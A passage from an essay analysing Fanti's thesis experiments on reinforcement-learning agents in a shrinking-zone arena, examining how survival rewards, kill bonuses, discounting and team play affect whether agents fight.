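With two agents, the medium level is hardly more hostile than the low one. It adds a penalty of 1 for each step an agent is dead, but the episode ends at the first death, so the penalty doesn't accumulate. Fanti reports that the two agents' totals differed by only 1.

The new ending matters much more, because a kill now stops the survivor's rewards. At Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could have lived another 50 steps gives up about 39.5 in discounted reward by killing its opponent and gets nothing in return.

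The medium setting is therefore close to the opposite of a zero-sum game. Both agents earn 1 per step while both are alive, so the reward encourages each to spare the other. Fanti suggests that fighting might still appear if the agents trained more on the last part of the episode, when there is little room left in the zone. Even then, killing the opponent would stop the killer's reward, and outliving it is worth only that difference of 1.

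The low setting is harder to interpret. Fanti saw no clear incentive to compete in it, but an opponent in range is dangerous and uses up healing items, and an agent that kills one loses nothing afterward. In Kehagias's duel with continuing payoffs, a player should always shoot at a rival that sometimes shoots. Agents in training try attacks at random, so each had reason to expect some from its opponents.

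A more mundane explanation is that striking carried no penalty, so agents that began by striking at random may never have had a reason to stop. The pacifists without boxes kept swinging at empty air, showing that a useless attack can easily survive training. In either case, the agents had a reason to hold back under the medium score but not under the low one.

#### Why the kill bonus did so little

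Fanti's explanation is that the agents still had more to gain by surviving than by killing. He suggests increasing the bonus, or dropping it and relying on indirect competition.

If every step counts equally, he is right about long episodes. An agent that makes the kill with 300 steps left gives up 300 points of survival reward for a bonus of 100. It could instead collect the survival reward first and make the kill at the end.

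But with discounting, even an endless life is worth only 100, so the lost survival reward can't by itself explain why the agents killed so rarely. The timing of a safe kill also happens not to matter. If the agent waits T steps and then kills, it gets 100 × (1 − 0.99^T) for surviving and 100 × 0.99^T for the kill, which add up to 100 for any T.

The risk of losing 100 can explain more of it. As in the earlier calculation for Neural MMO, let p be the chance that an attack kills the opponent and q the chance that it kills the attacker. If waiting is worth w, attacking pays when

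p(100 − w) > q(100 + w)

Waiting has a cost too, because the zone will eventually kill one of the agents and end the episode. If each is equally likely to die first, an agent has an even chance of losing 100 at that point. This gives the following values:

| Steps until the zone kills one agent | Survival pay still to come | Value of waiting (w) | An attack pays if p/q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
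| 200 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 18.2 | −22.7 | 0.6 |

With 200 steps to go, an agent should attack only if it is nine times as likely to kill as to be killed. For evenly matched agents, attacking becomes worthwhile about 40 steps before the zone would decide the outcome. Very near the end, even an agent that will probably lose the fight should attack, because it is likely to lose 100 points anyway if it waits.

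None of this is in Fanti's thesis, and it simplifies the arena a good deal by assuming that the agents know when the zone will kill them and that neither attacks in the meantime. But it supports part of his view, since avoiding early fights was sensible. It also supports his remedy of raising the bonus. With 100 steps left, an increase from 100 to 300 would lower the required ratio from 2.6 to about 0.6, making an even fight worthwhile.

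The calculation predicts a fight near the end, but Fanti didn't regularly see one. In some episodes, one agent killed the other early. In others, the two never met and died when the zone forced them out, or sooner because they wandered outside it. The early kills brought poor rewards, as expected, because the killer's bonus cancels the victim's penalty, so the average depends only on how long the episode lasted.

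Short training may explain some of this. Killing takes skill, because the agent has to steer its body until the weapon touches a moving target. The number of kills was still rising slowly when training stopped.

### Why teams did not become pacifists

Fanti repeated the experiment with two teams of two, sharing rewards within each team and using the same three levels. Kills again stayed below one per episode and were lowest at the medium level. This time, however, even the medium agents attacked opponents that came within reach, though they didn't go looking for them.

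The ending rule may explain this. An episode now ended when only one team had anyone left alive, so a team could kill one opponent and keep collecting reward until it killed the second. Under this reward, an agent in a duel had to spare its opponent at all times, while a team had to spare only the last one. To do that, an agent would have to keep track of how many opponents were alive, which is harder to learn than never hitting anybody.

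Fanti instead attributes this to the shared rewards. Losing one teammate didn't directly reduce the team's reward, so agents had less reason to be careful. At the low and medium levels, rewards rose until about 4 million steps and then fell, as agents spread out across the room and spent more time outside the zone. He thinks they may have learned that it was dangerous to stand near others, since a blow did far more damage than the zone. The medium agents in the duels had no such reason to keep away, because their opponents had stopped hitting them.
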